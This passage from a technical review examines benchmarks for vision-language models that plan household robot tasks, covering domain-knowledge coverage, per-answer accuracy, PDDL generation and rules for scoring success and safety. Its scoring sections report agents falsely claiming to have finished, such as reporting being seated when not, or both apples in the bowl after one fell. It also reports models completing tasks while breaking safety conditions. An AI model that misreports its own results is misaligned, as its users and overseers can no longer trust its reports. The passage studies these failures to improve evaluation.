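Hidden facts also make memory part of the test. Yuan and colleagues trained a model that normally receives its last five observations and actions, a map, and a description of how objects are arranged. Its success rate fell from 67% to zero without the recent observations and actions, and to 52% without the map and description. They did not match random seeds across these runs, so only the first drop is clearly too large to be chance.

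DKPROMPT withholds little information from the planner. For example, it specifies from the start that the cup is in the cabinet, and it uses the camera mainly to detect failures.

#### AsgardBench

In *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), the hidden facts are mostly the condition of objects: whether a mug is dirty, whether it already contains coffee, or what is lying in the sink. The benchmark, from Microsoft Research, runs in AI2-THOR and has 108 instances of 12 task types. All but six take place in kitchens.

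One instruction can need different actions depending on these facts. Suppose the model has to make coffee, drink it, then wash the mug and put it away. Its first plan is to take the mug to the coffee machine. The next image shows that the mug is dirty, so the model has to take it to the sink first. It finds a wine bottle and a potato in the sink, and under the benchmark's rules the faucet will not run with food there. The model has to clear the sink and wash the mug before it can make coffee. Tupini and colleagues show 92 different plans that branch from this instruction on the project page.

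To generate the instances, their software places the relevant objects at random on visible surfaces, makes some of them dirty or full, and removes duplicates and lookalikes, such as a pepper shaker almost identical to the salt shaker. A program with perfect knowledge of the scene then attempts the task, and the software keeps only the configurations that the program solves. Every model gets the same 108 instances.

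The model writes a complete plan at every turn, but the simulator carries out only the first action. The model then receives images from before and after the action, a list of its past actions marked "success" or "failure", its previous plan and its own notes. The prompt also lists the rules of this world and the objects in the scene. A "find" action puts the robot in front of an object, so the model does not have to navigate. A run ends early after ten impossible actions in a row or more than eight repetitions of the same action or sequence. Otherwise, the limit is 1.5 times the number of steps in the known solution, with a minimum of 15. If the model is still doing something new, the limit rises to twice the number of steps in the known solution, with a minimum of 20.

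Tupini and colleagues also ran the models without images, and varied the feedback. "Explained" feedback gives the reason for a failure, for example that a mug must be in the sink before the robot can clean it. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Images, success or failure | Images, no feedback | No images, success or failure | No images, explained | No images, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
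| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | – | 36.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | – | 35.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3 | – | 25.0 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 55.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 26.9 | 13.9 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6 | 23.1 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 21.3 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 16.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 4.6 |

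Images at least doubled the success rate of the seven best models, so the important facts are in the images. But feedback can reveal the same facts. Qwen3-VL succeeded more often with explanations and no images (38.3%) than with images and only "success" or "failure" as feedback (32.4%). The wording of error messages therefore affects how much of the world is hidden, and a builder who adds helpful messages late in development may create a benchmark that models can solve by reading the feedback instead of interpreting the images.

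The weaker models often got stuck repeating themselves or trying impossible actions, such as picking up an object with their hands full. The stronger ones more often ran out of steps. Some errors came from misreading the image. GPT-4o, for example, incorrectly identified a pan as being on fire because of a reflection.

Everything that could surprise the robot is present from the start, whereas DKPROMPT injects random failures as the robot acts. An action here normally fails because the model chose an impossible action. A robot that could see the whole kitchen, including the inside of the mug, could therefore plan once and follow the plan to the end. That would not work in DKPROMPT, because the robot cannot foresee that the knife will slip.

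### Familiar to the model all the same

A classical planner may have no way to represent a dirty mug, but a commercial VLM has trained on enormous amounts of internet text and images in which people routinely wash mugs, crack eggs and reheat pies. Its training data therefore covers situations like these that are unforeseen for the planner. The system of Ding and colleagues depends on this kind of prior knowledge. When the cup is dirty, the system can serve the water in a bowl because GPT-3 already encodes the fact that a bowl holds water.

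The scenes may also be familiar to newer models, which may have trained on published benchmark material and memorised parts of it. AI2-THOR dates from 2017, and researchers have published many images and solutions from it. The BEHAVIOR-1K activities are public, and Microsoft has put AsgardBench on GitHub.

AsgardBench's design makes the domain more familiar in some respects. AI2-THOR shows a held object floating at the bottom of the image. Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand over it, partly because they expected images with a hand to be closer to the models' training data. All six models they tested without the hand did worse, and GLM-4.6V's success rate fell by half. Kimi-K2.5 completed 14% of the tasks with neither images nor feedback, using only the instruction, the rules and examples in the prompt, and whatever it already knew about kitchens.

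Prior knowledge helps less with random failures. A model that has memorised every kitchen in OmniGibson still cannot tell whether the next grasp will work, although it may well know that robots drop things and that it should check. MAGMA-Bench uses new names, which removes some of the help that a model gets from familiar words. A benchmark designer could go further and invent the rules. AsgardBench has a few arbitrary rules, such as putting whole potatoes in a bowl but fried slices on a plate, though the prompt includes them.

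Familiar tasks are a fair test for a household robot, since most of what it encounters will be ordinary and it should use its prior knowledge. But a good score on everyday chores is not evidence that the model can handle a workplace whose objects and rules are new to it.

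## Specifying domain knowledge and measuring how much of it is tested

The domain knowledge of a workplace includes its object types, its predicates, and its rules, which are written as preconditions and effects. One rule in the egg chore is that the robot must hold a knife before it can cut.

Developers can give a system a rule about cutting as a precondition in the planner's file, a sentence in the prompt (as in AsgardBench), or a yes-or-no question about the image. The model can also write the rule itself, but a mistake in it then affects every plan that involves cutting.

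A benchmark can list a rule without testing it. A domain file might define 50 actions when the tasks need only five, or the simulator might supply the facts that the VLM was supposed to recognise.

### Checking a domain file by hand

Zhang and colleagues gave DKPROMPT's planner 17 predicates and 13 actions, few enough to check by hand. No action uses the predicate "frozen", so the planner treats frozen and thawed pies the same. The cutting action accepts any object, so a plan could include cutting the oven in half. Neither problem affects the five chores.

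Dropped objects are a more serious case. The file has a predicate for things on the floor, but both of its grasping actions require the object to be on top of something or inside something. A planner that has recorded the knife only as "on floor" cannot pick it up again. If every dropped knife ended the episode, the robot could complete only about 40% of egg episodes:

2/3 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.4

The first 2/3 is the chance that the robot grasps the knife before it falls, given that the robot can retry after a harmless failure. The 0.9 is the chance that the robot keeps hold of the knife on the way to the egg, and the last 2/3 is the chance that the cut works before the knife falls. With GPT-4, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. The software probably records a dropped knife as lying on top of the floor, which is valid because the file classifies floors as furniture.

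A domain file can also make a correct answer look wrong. The file lists the object no longer being in view as an effect of grasping it. If the camera shows the knife in the gripper, a VLM should answer "yes" when asked whether the knife is in view, but the software would take that answer to mean that the expected effect had not occurred, and replan. The new plan would probably be the same, so the success rate would suffer little. But anyone who measured the VLM's accuracy against the file would count a correct answer as a mistake.

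### Three coverage ratios

Zhang and colleagues report success rates but not how much of the domain knowledge their tests cover. A benchmark builder can measure this with three simple ratios, calculated from the domain file, the task list and the list of possible failures. These ratios are not an established standard.

Task use = predicates and actions that at least one task needs ÷ all predicates and actions in the file

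Question coverage = preconditions and effects that the software asks the VLM about ÷ all preconditions and effects in the file

Failure coverage = situations that a checked predicate can reveal ÷ all situations that the benchmark can produce

If the bottles end up on the floor, DKPROMPT's five chores together need 29 of the 30 actions and predicates in its domain. These are all 13 actions and every predicate except "frozen".

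Question coverage is much lower. Zhang and colleagues found that VLMs often gave contradictory answers, for instance that an apple the robot had just picked up was both in its hand and on the table. They therefore asked only about predicates that they expected a VLM to see. The rest they read from the simulator or assumed to be true. The following counts come from applying their classification to the published file:

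| Source of the value | Predicates | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, from the image | in view, closed, inside, halved, on floor, on top, cooked | 18 | 12 |
| Simulator | hand empty, in hand, hot | 12 | 11 |
| Always assumed true | turned on, filled, in room, in source | 6 | 3 |
| Not classified in the paper | found, filled sink, frozen | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 17 predicates | 49 | 29 |

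The VLM answers questions about seven of the 17 predicates (41%), which account for 30 of the 78 preconditions and effects (38%). The count leaves out four conditional effects, such as the rule that a container's contents move with it when the robot puts it somewhere else.

Even 38% is an upper limit, because the VLM may answer "skip". The software then leaves the planner's fact unchanged, so each skip adds another assumption. A benchmark that allows skipping should report how often each model skips.

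The information the simulator supplies matters most for grasping, which fails half the time. It gives error-free values for "in hand" and "hand empty", which show whether a grasp worked, so the VLM never has to notice that the gripper is empty. The rival methods received the same help, so the comparison is fair, but none of the scores measures the ability to see a failed grasp. On a real robot arm, where no simulator could supply the answer, Zhang and colleagues asked the VLM whether the grasp had worked.

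### Failures that nobody checks for

DKPROMPT can produce 17 situations. The checked predicates can directly reveal 14 of them, if we count facts from both the VLM and the simulator. The exceptions are a faucet that does not open, a cup that is only partly full, and a switch that stays off.

"Filled" is one of the predicates the software assumes to be true, so it records the cup as filled even if the cup is only partly full. The robot carries the cup to the microwave, and the VLM is never asked later how much water it holds. If the goal requires a full cup, the episode fails even though the VLM answered every question correctly.

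Adding a question about the water would not be enough to fix this. If the answer were "no", the planner would normally try to fill the cup again, but the simulator requires a container to be empty before it can be filled. The domain file has no predicate for "empty" and no action for pouring water out. To make recovery possible, a builder would have to add both or relax the simulator's condition.

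A failure to switch on an appliance may be detected indirectly. The software assumes that the appliance is on, but switching it on should also make the food hot or the water cooked. For the oven, the simulator reports whether the pie is hot, so the planner detects the failure. For the microwave, the VLM has to judge whether the water is cooked. Including this indirect evidence raises failure coverage from 14 to 15 of 17.

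The microwave check is weaker than it looks, however, because the VLM has to judge the water's condition through a closed door, from an image 256 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues list "cooked" as a visible predicate, which is reasonable for many foods, but the only action in their file that makes anything cooked is heating water in a microwave whose door must be closed. Whether a predicate is visible can depend on the action and the object, so a builder should classify each use of it separately.

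Counting situations equally also ignores how common each one is. Partly full cups are rare compared with failed grasps, so a builder could weight each situation by its probability. Even then, a rare failure that no check can reveal limits the score, and a better VLM will not raise that limit.

### Why accurate answers do not add up to finished tasks

More questions improve coverage, but each one gives the VLM another chance to make a mistake. If a VLM answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through n questions without an error is:

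P(no errors) = aⁿ

By the classification above, an egg episode in which no action fails requires eight answers from the VLM, and boiling water requires 23. In *ViPlan*, an episode can require up to 120. Merler and colleagues have the VLM evaluate every visible predicate at the start, check preconditions and effects around each action, and evaluate everything again whenever an answer contradicts the plan. This requires many more answers, but it can inform the planner of side effects that an action's listed effects don't include, such as a bowl that the robot knocked over while moving another one.

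| Accuracy per answer | 8 answers (egg) | 23 answers (boiling water) | 120 answers (*ViPlan* maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| 98% | 85% | 63% | 9% |
| 99% | 92% | 79% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

If any single error made an episode fail, a VLM with 99% accuracy would complete only about 30% of the longest episodes. It would need about 99.4% accuracy to complete half of them.

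Accuracy in *ViPlan*'s household tasks was far below that. These are the results of three models on the hard tasks, in percent, when they answered without reasoning first:

| | GPT-5.2 | Mistral-Small-3.1 | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 98 | 99 | 87 |
| Inside | 88 | 96 | 85 |
| On top | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Next to | 73 | 78 | 63 |
| Open | 53 | 72 | 38 |
| Reachable | 63 | 40 | 50 |
| All answers | 82 | 83 | 75 |
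| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The least accurate of the three models was the only one to complete any tasks, though it completed only two of 25 (8%). Similarly, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 65% on simple tasks to 82% on hard ones, while its success rate fell from 16% to zero. One possible reason is that larger tasks involve more objects and therefore more easy questions, such as whether a robot with a book in its hand is also holding a bowl. Correct answers to these questions raise the average accuracy without helping the robot complete the task.

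The average also hides consistent errors. Mistral-Small-3.1 was right about "reachable" only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance and means it leaned towards the wrong answer. Near-perfect accuracy on "holding" cannot make up for this if a plan depends on "reachable" at every grasp.

#### Are the errors independent?

Results from Blocksworld suggest that the formula is a poor guide to actual success rates. In one version of this domain, Merler and colleagues made each move fail with a probability of 10%. On the hard problems, three models had the same accuracy of 98%:

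| Model | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 98% | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 98% | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98% | 4 of 25 (16%) |

For episodes with 120 answers, the formula predicts a success rate of 9% for all three. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since true accuracies between 97.5% and 98.5% would give predicted success rates of only 5% to 16%.

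Some errors are harmless, such as wrong answers about "left of", which no action in Blocksworld uses. Other errors lead to a fresh check of the whole scene, which may correct them. Many episodes also need fewer than 120 answers. All of this would make the formula too pessimistic.

Errors also tend to cluster. Merler and colleagues set the models to always give the same answer to the same question and image, so asking again does not help until one of them changes. A confusing image can cause several errors in one episode while other episodes have none. For a given average accuracy, this clustering leaves more episodes free of errors than the formula predicts.

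The 8B model's low score probably has to do with which predicate it got wrong. In a related test without random failures, where the models reasoned before answering, the 8B model was right 87% of the time about whether a block was clear (had no other block on top of it). The two larger models were right 99% and 98% of the time. All three scored 100% on "left of" and "right of". The robot can only move a clear block, so errors about this predicate directly affect the choice of moves, but they barely lower the average because there are many easy questions about columns.

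A false "no" about a precondition can leave the planner without a plan, as with the orange block, while a false "yes" leads the robot to attempt an impossible action. A benchmark should therefore report the two kinds of error separately for each predicate. It would also help to report how often the VLM is right about all the facts the next action depends on, since one wrong fact can stop the action.

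### When the model writes the domain knowledge

In the work described so far, people wrote the domain file and the VLM only supplied facts. The VLM does more in a study by He and colleagues. It receives photographs, an instruction and a finished domain file, and writes the classical planner's problem file, which contains the objects, initial state and goal. The domain file already contains the preconditions and effects, so this tests whether the VLM can describe a situation in a given vocabulary rather than whether it knows the rules.

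GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B were tested on three sets of problems. The first is an existing set of ten simulated Blocksworld scenes. The second, built for the study, has 102 arrangements of real blocks, each photographed from four angles by a camera on a robot arm. The images include blur and partly hidden blocks, and its plans average 12 steps. The third has 150 household tasks from ALFRED, with an average of four to six images each.

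A PDDL problem file can contain a syntax error, be readable but lead to no plan, or lead to a plan that does not reach the goal from the true initial state. Every file from both models passed the syntax check, so writing valid PDDL was no longer the obstacle, at least for problem files.

The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. He and colleagues measured this with precision and recall:

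precision = correct facts written ÷ all facts written

recall = correct facts written ÷ all facts in the reference file

Recall was consistently lower. For example, when a single block is on the table, the model should output both that the block is on the table and that it is clear, but it often output only one of these facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner treats the missing fact as false and cannot move the block.

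One remedy is to list every possible fact and ask the VLM about each one separately. This gives complete question coverage of the initial state, but is of little use if the additional answers are unreliable. When He et al. tested this approach, it performed worst of their five ways of producing a problem file. Qwen3-VL did better when it first described the scene in ordinary language, but GPT-5.2 did about as well or better when it wrote the file directly.

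All five methods still beat asking the model for a plan directly, but this evidence is too weak to support the title's claim that VLMs cannot plan. He and colleagues limited each output to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves little room to reason through a 12-step plan. They also used the reference solution to choose the ALFRED images, keeping only those that show an object the plan needs, so the models did not have to find out where to look. The plans were run in a symbolic check in which no action fails, so a correct description of the starting state was enough.

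#### Writing the rules as well

Some text-only systems also write the actions. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (2024), a language model wrote PDDL and refined it after trying it in the environment. This solved 66% of tasks, compared with 29% when GPT-4 planned directly. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The most helpful techniques were having the model revise its file after feedback from the planner and having it write in a Python version of PDDL first. The Python version presumably helped because models are trained on far more Python. Forcing the output to follow PDDL's grammar did not help.

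Planner feedback is also central to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for translating ordinary language into PDDL. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a faulty translation can lead to unsafe behaviour later.

A planner can report that a file is unreadable or that no plan exists, but it cannot detect that a rule is false. Suppose that a model writes the cutting action but omits the requirement that the robot hold a knife. The planner then returns a shorter plan, which is to find the egg and cut it, and reports success. The mistake shows up only when someone runs the plan in a simulator with the correct rule or compares the file with a reliable one.

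Two domain files can describe the same world with different predicates, so comparing their wording is not enough. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines* describes an alternative called Heuristic Domain Equivalence, which tests a generated domain on planning problems with known solutions. Checking plans exhaustively in this way takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on which problems are used. If none of them involves cutting, the test will not detect that the domain is missing the rule that cutting requires a knife. The builder needs problems that exercise each rule, including some that should have no solution, such as halving an egg in a kitchen without a knife.

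#### Rules in ordinary language

Liu and colleagues' NL-PDDL keeps preconditions and effects but expresses them in ordinary language instead of a fixed formal vocabulary. If the goal is to heat the bread and the available action is to toast it, a classical planner can't match the two because the wording differs. NL-PDDL uses commonsense reasoning to determine whether one statement follows from another, so it can recognize that toasted bread is also heated bread.

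The planner works backwards from the goal, a method known as regression. For an action a that helps to achieve the goal G and does not undo any part of it, the conditions that must hold beforehand are:

G′ = (G − facts that a makes true) ∪ preconditions of a

In the egg chore, the planner works backward from the goal of a halved egg. To cut the egg, the robot must be holding the knife and be next to the egg. Finding the egg meets the second condition. To grasp the knife, the robot must be next to it with an empty hand, and the knife must be on some surface. The planner can leave the surface unspecified and have the robot look for the knife, so the plan determines what the robot should observe. The size of the calculation does not depend on the number of objects in the house, because the planner does not go through all of them.

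Liu and colleagues tested the method in Blocksworld and in ALFWorld, a household environment, using both text and images. The method substantially outperformed existing ones and held up better on longer tasks and more complex goals.

Ordinary language makes coverage harder to measure. A PDDL file has a fixed number of predicates, so a builder can report that the VLM answers questions about seven of 17. In NL-PDDL, "the bread is hot", "the bread is heated" and "the bread is toasted" may or may not count as separate predicates, depending on whether the model treats one as following from another. A builder can still count the actions and possible failures, but the model's inferences about meaning become part of the domain knowledge. The benchmark has to test those too, with pairs such as "heat" and "freeze", where neither follows from the other.

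## Defining and scoring task success

However a builder writes down the domain knowledge, a benchmark also needs a rule for turning the end of an episode into a score. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, use the strict rule that most benchmarks share. Their Embodied Agent Arena contains 1,000 test cases, mostly from existing benchmarks, and they ran ten VLMs on it. For tasks in which the model acts, the rule amounts to:

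Success = g₁(s_T) × g₂(s_T) × … × g_K(s_T)

Here s_T is the state in which the episode ends, and K is the number of goal predicates. Each g equals 1 if its predicate is true in that state and 0 otherwise. Success is therefore 1 only if every goal predicate holds at the end.

The rule checks only whether the final state satisfies the listed predicates, so a robot can pass the egg task with both halves on the floor. The result can also depend on when the check is made, since a tower of blocks may stand when the robot lets go and fall a second later. One of the Arena's tasks, in which a robot arm places a sphere on a support, addresses this by requiring that the arm has released the sphere and that the sphere is motionless.

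### Ending, claiming and succeeding

An Arena episode can end because the agent stops, the simulator reaches a terminal state, a step or token limit runs out, or the software fails. The scoring software then checks the result without relying on what the agent said about it. A log should record three things separately: why the episode ended, whether the agent claimed to have finished, and whether the goal was true. These Arena episodes all involve walking to an object or sitting on it:

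| Task and model | Why it ended | Agent's claim | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a chair, Gemini 4 Argon | Agent stopped | Arrived | Success |
| Sit on a couch, Gemini 4 Argon | Agent stopped | Seated | Failure |
| Go to a plant, Qwen 3.5 27B | Budget ran out | None | Failure, although the body was at the plant |
| Sit on a target, Qwen 3.8 Max (two episodes) | Error at the model's provider | None | Failure |

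Recording only a 0 for each of the last three rows would hide how they differ. The couch episode contains a false claim, the plant episode contains an arrival that the model never acted on, and the provider errors give little information about the model.

The tasks come from a benchmark by Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCLAW*, where a VLM controls a simulated human body. Every half second it picks a small movement, such as a step, a turn or sitting down. The main navigation score requires the body to be within 20 cm of the target and the model to stop there of its own accord. Sitting requires the pelvis to be touching the target when the model stops. Siyao and colleagues also scored the same episodes on position and contact alone (all figures in percent):

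| Model | Reached target and stopped | Reached target | Sat on target and stopped | Sat on target at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 42.4 | 44.7 | 16.8 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.7 | 35.6 | 11.1 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.9 | 34.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 27.7 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.8 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The success rule changes how models rank. At navigation, Gemini 2.5 is well ahead of GPT-5.5 if the model has to stop at the target, but behind it if reaching the target is enough. The distance threshold also affects some models more than others. Loosening it from 20 cm to 1 m, while still requiring a stop, raised Gemini 3.1's success rate from 42.4% to 52.5% but GPT-5.5's only from 13.9% to 15.5%.

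Requiring a household robot to stop when it finishes is reasonable, because one that doesn't know it has finished may undo its own work. Some HumanCLAW agents sat down correctly and then turned until they slid off the seat. But stopping is a separate ability from reaching the goal, so a benchmark should publish both numbers.

### When the model and the scorer disagree

One Arena task, taken from ALFRED, is to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash washed the soap and placed it in an object named "Bathtub" in the simulator, which met one of the three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same state, then moved the soap to "BathtubBasin", which met all three. Qwen 3.8 Max also switched to the basin after inspecting the bathtub.

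Clean soap in the wrong part of the tub earns one point out of three, perhaps because the conditions overlap: the soap is clean, there is soap in the basin, and the soap in the basin is clean. Putting the soap in the wrong place would then fail the last two conditions.

This failure is mostly due to the success criterion. A person who asked for the soap to go in the bathtub would be satisfied with either outcome. DeepSeek's model could have noticed that the task was incomplete, as other models did, so the comparison between models is still informative. But it partly measures how well they work out the simulator's names for objects. The builder could fix this by accepting both objects or by naming the basin in the instruction.

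Sitting is a harder case. The Arena has eight sitting tasks, and all ten models failed every one, for 80 failed episodes in total. On one couch task, both Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model issued "sit", reported being seated and stopped. The check marked both attempts as failures, but its output does not identify which pose or contact condition was unmet.

HumanCLAW's results show that a model can pass the test. Across nine models, the agent reached the seat and stopped in 726 episodes, then sat properly in 213 of them (29%). In 58% of the other 513, it lowered its body with no seat underneath. That is not sitting, so the requirement of contact is sound and the model's claim to be seated is wrong. The interface is partly responsible, because it gives the model camera images and text but no sense of touch. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that a contact signal may be what is missing.

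This does not fully clear the Arena's scorer, however. In at least 22 of its sitting episodes, the agent came within 20 cm of the target and issued "sit", and every one failed. If each attempt had HumanCLAW's 29% chance of success, 22 failures in a row would happen about once in 2,000 times:

0.71²² ≈ 0.0005

The real odds are less extreme, because the models attempted the same eight tasks and the software may have guided them differently from HumanCLAW's models. Still, the gap is large enough that someone should watch those 22 episodes before attributing all of them to the models.

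### What other rules reward

Strict success treats a robot that misses one condition of ten like a robot that never moved. The simplest form of partial credit is the goal-condition score:

Goal-condition score = number of true goal predicates ÷ K

A partial-credit score separates near misses from hopeless attempts, which is useful when most episodes fail. But the score depends heavily on how the benchmark's builder divides the goal, as the soap task shows. Credit for intermediate events can reflect the task's purpose even less. On four kitchen chores, Huang and colleagues gave credit for approaching an object, lifting it and releasing it stably. Gemini 4 Argon earned 83% of the available points without completing any of the chores, which was possible because no points depended on where the object ended up.

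Missing records can distort partial credit as well. Claude Fable 5.1 completed all five tasks from one robot-arm benchmark but scored only 80% on their intermediate steps, because the logs did not show every step and a missing record counted as zero. On five BEHAVIOR-1K chores, three of the agents had usable records for only one chore and received zeros for the other four, so they could not have scored above 20%.

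Some tasks have a fixed order, and for those a benchmark can count consecutive subgoals. In CALVIN, a tabletop benchmark for a robot arm, an episode consists of five subgoals, and the score is the number completed before the first failure. The Arena's ten models each attempted ten such sequences:

| Subgoals completed in a row | Episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 60 |
| At least 2 | 40 |
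| At least 3 | 25 |
| At least 4 | 18 |
| All 5 | 9 |

The average is 1.52 subgoals, while the strict success rate is 9%. Counting this way shows where the sequences fail. For example, half of the episodes that reached the fourth subgoal failed at the fifth. But it favours early progress, because a robot that fails the first subgoal scores zero even if it could have done the other four.

Path efficiency adds a penalty for detours. A common formula is:

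Efficiency = Success × L* ÷ max(L, L*)

L is the number of steps the robot took, and L* is the number in a good reference solution. Claude Opus 5.5 finished one CALVIN sequence in 18 rounds, and DeepSeek's model finished it in 37. If 18 rounds were the reference, they would score 100% and 49%. DeepSeek's model spent 11 of its rounds retrieving a block after an attempt to carry it left it back at table height.

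The formula must keep the success factor because a failed attempt can take less time than a successful one. On a task to open a kitchen drawer, DeepSeek's model used up its rounds in 195 seconds without opening it, while Gemini 4 Argon opened it in 348 seconds.

Matching a reference plan, the method of GroundedPlanBench, rewards a model for planning as the annotators did, whether or not the plan would work.

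#### A language model as judge

A language model can compare answers more flexibly than a program that looks for exact matches. *Plan-Bench* uses one as a judge because 516 of its 699 questions are open-ended. (The 699 were selected from more than 2,500 by unanimous approval of three reviewers.) The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives the tested model's answer and the correct answer. Where several answers are valid, it also receives a hint listing the acceptable variations, such as two steps that can be done in either order or another name for an object.

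The developers checked 200 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. That is a good result, but zero errors in a sample does not mean an error rate of zero. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with it, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%

A judge with a 1.5% error rate would still make no errors in 200 checks about 5% of the time. The multiple-choice answers are presumably easier to judge than the open-ended ones. If the sample had the same mix as the benchmark, about 148 of the 200 answers were open-ended, and a judge with an error rate of about 2% on those would make no errors on them equally often.

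Errors of this size would probably not change the order at the top of the table, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.0% and Kimi-K3 70.2%, but they could reverse the order of Gemma 4 12B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which scored 28.5% and 27.0%. The 200 checks apply only to written answers graded against a key. A judge that decides from images whether a robot has tidied a room would need its own validation, ideally against the simulator's record of where everything is.

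### Safety during the episode

Lu, Chen and colleagues argue in *IS-Bench* that safety should be checked while the episode is running, because a check of the final state can miss unsafe steps. For example, if a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the apple ends up on a clean plate and the final check finds nothing wrong. Their benchmark adds 388 safety risks to 161 household scenarios in OmniGibson.

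Each risk has a safety condition and a trigger, the action that makes the condition relevant. For about a quarter of the risks, the condition must be true before the action. For instance, the plate must be free of stains before the robot puts food on it, and there must be no electrical appliance next to a mug before the robot pours tea. For the rest, the robot must do something after the action, such as turning off the stove. A benchmark designer could often add these later requirements to the ordinary goal, for example as "stove is off", but conditions that must be true before an action have to be checked during the episode.

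An episode counts as a safe success only if the robot reaches the goal and meets every safety condition that it triggered:

Safe success = Success × (1 if all triggered safety conditions were met, otherwise 0)

Lu and colleagues tested each model with a general reminder to consider hazards, with an instruction to list the risks before planning, and with the exact safety conditions. These are the rates in percent for three models, all from 2025 or earlier:

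| Model | General reminder: success | Safe success | List risks first: success | Safe success | Exact conditions: success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 53.8 | 33.8 | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 52.5 | 66.2 | 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 83.8 | 66.3 |

With the general reminder, more than half of GPT-4o's successes were unsafe. It met 82% of the triggered conditions that required action afterwards but only 17% of those that required precautions. Asking it to list risks first made it more careful, but it completed fewer tasks, and its rate of safe success did not change. Including the exact conditions in the prompt doubled that rate, which suggests that the model could usually avoid a hazard when the prompt described it.

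Newer models may well do better, but the gap between the two scores is a good reason to treat safety as part of success. If a robot cooks dinner but leaves the stove burning, its user would not consider the task 75% complete.

The share of triggered conditions that a model meets is useful for diagnosis but misleading as the main score. With the exact conditions in its prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of the precautions it triggered but completed only 1.8% of the tasks, so it presumably reached a risky action in very few episodes. The scores also cover only hazards on the benchmark's list, and nobody else is in the house to create new ones.

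### One episode under five rules

An invented chore shows how far the rules can diverge. The robot has to move two apples from the fridge to a bowl on the counter and leave the fridge closed. The goal has three conditions: apple 1 is in the bowl, apple 2 is in the bowl, and the fridge is closed. The robot's skills include any walking, and the reference plan has six actions. This is the log:

1. Open fridge: success.
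2. Grasp apple 1: success.
3. Place apple 1 in bowl: success.
4. Grasp apple 2: success.
5. Place apple 2 in bowl: the apple drops to the floor.
6. Close fridge: success.
7. The agent stops and reports that both apples are in the bowl.

In a second version, the robot notices the drop, picks up apple 2, places it in the bowl and then closes the fridge. That takes eight actions.

| Rule | Apple left on the floor | Apple picked up |
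|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 0% | 100% |
| Goal-condition score | 67% | 100% |
| Consecutive subgoals (apple 1, apple 2, fridge) | 33% | 100% |
| Path efficiency | 0% | 75% |
| Exact match with the reference plan | 100% | 0% |

The failed episode scores anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the scoring rule. Exact matching gives it a higher score than the successful one, because the robot called the six planned actions in the planned order and the rule doesn't check what happened to the apple. A language model that judged the episode from the list of actions and the closing message might also pass it, unless it was given the outcome of step 5 or a final image.

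If the benchmark has a safety rule that the robot must wash food that has been on the floor before serving it, the second version completes the task but breaks the rule. The first version has a better safety record because the robot leaves the apple on the floor, so the rule never applies.

### Auditing the scorer

A builder should test the scorer before testing any models, starting with known solutions. For every task, Lu and colleagues had people run a reference plan in the simulator and confirm that it worked and dealt with all the risks. Each of these runs should score 100%. The builder should then break each plan, one action at a time. For example, if the apple plan still passes without its last action, the scorer is not checking the fridge door.

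An agent that does nothing and immediately reports success is just as informative. Its strict success rate should be zero, and any task it passes has a goal that was already true at the start. Its partial credit may be higher than expected. In the apple chore it would get 33%, because the fridge starts out closed. The builder can drop such conditions from the partial score or correct for them:

Corrected score = (score − do-nothing score) ÷ (1 − do-nothing score)

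This lowers the goal-condition score from 67% to 50% for the episode with the apple on the floor. Dropping the fridge condition would also give 50%, but a robot would then no longer lose points for leaving the door open.

Once there are real episodes, people should watch a sample and score it without seeing the software's verdict. They need separate samples of successes and failures. In a random sample of 200 sitting episodes by GPT-5.5, only about seven would be successes, too few to reveal much about false passes. The two samples then give a corrected success rate:

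Corrected rate = S × (1 − a) + (1 − S) × b

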